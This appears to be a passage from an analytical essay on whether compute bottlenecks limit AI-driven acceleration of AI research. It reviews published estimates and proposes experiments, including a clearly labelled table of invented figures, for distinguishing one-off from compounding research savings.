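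Estimates of $q$ from the rest of the economy range from about $-1.2$ to $-0.15$. Forethought estimates that $q$ is between $-0.2$ and 0 for AI research, partly because of the methods in the earlier sections. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent options. Forethought based this estimate on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measured savings. Studies have measured speedups of around 2-fold from better selection by language models, which is compatible with any of these values of $q$.

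Forethought also replies that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that a lab can run only a fixed number of those. Forethought responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But total research compute and the number of researchers also grew in those years, so it doesn't show what would happen with compute held fixed.

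A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found evidence for the sceptics' view in a literature review and some small tests. Historically, the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that continues, selection methods will save less compute on the largest advances than on small improvements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour can replace each other. When they account for the growing size of the best models, each needs the other, and compute becomes a bottleneck. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute well enough for large ones, a question that rank reversals raise.

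*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues) uses the term "growth spurt" for the outcome that the ceiling calculations suggest. If training a model requires two processes whose compute adds up, and AI improves only one of them, progress speeds up until the other takes nearly all the compute. The paper's example is low-level code that runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity, so it can improve at most twofold. Search fits this pattern when the confirmation and final runs don't shrink.

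Cunningham and colleagues also work out when acceleration would sustain itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, by about 4.5 points. Progress keeps its pace without more people or hardware if that gain doubles research effort, which requires each point to make AI research about 15% more productive. They put the current figure at roughly 9%, enough to raise effort about 1.5-fold. The 9% is very uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also puts the returns below the threshold for self-sustaining progress when it treats compute as a fixed input, at about a third of its estimate without compute.

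### Telling a one-off gain from a continuing one

A team can't tell whether its savings compound by watching its own compute per finding, because findings get harder as a recipe improves. It needs a comparison that faces the same difficulty. Suppose it divides its research into cycles, and in each one runs the same problem with random search and with its selection method. These are invented figures for GPU-hours per confirmed finding:

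| Cycle | Random search | Method with a one-off gain | Method whose gain compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 520 | 260 | 220 |
| 3 | 680 | 340 | 240 |
| 4 | 880 | 440 | 260 |

Compute per finding rises in every column. The saving from the one-off gain stays at 2-fold, while the saving from the compounding gain grows from 2-fold to 3.4-fold.

A better control than random search is a frozen copy of the team's own tools, with the language model and records from the first cycle. If the updated tools' advantage over the frozen copy grows with each cycle, the savings are compounding. Adding a version with new records but the old language model would show whether the records or the model are responsible. The compute each version uses for its predictions and records must count toward the same budget.

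Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways labs could measure the wider bottleneck. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because this is expensive, they propose using AI agents in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labs could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, which would replace the guesses about $f$.

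Any of these comparisons needs many problems. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 2.3-fold saving in one cycle, like Jaffe and Sherburn's, from a 3.4-fold saving in a later one would require about 12 times as many problems per measurement as they used.
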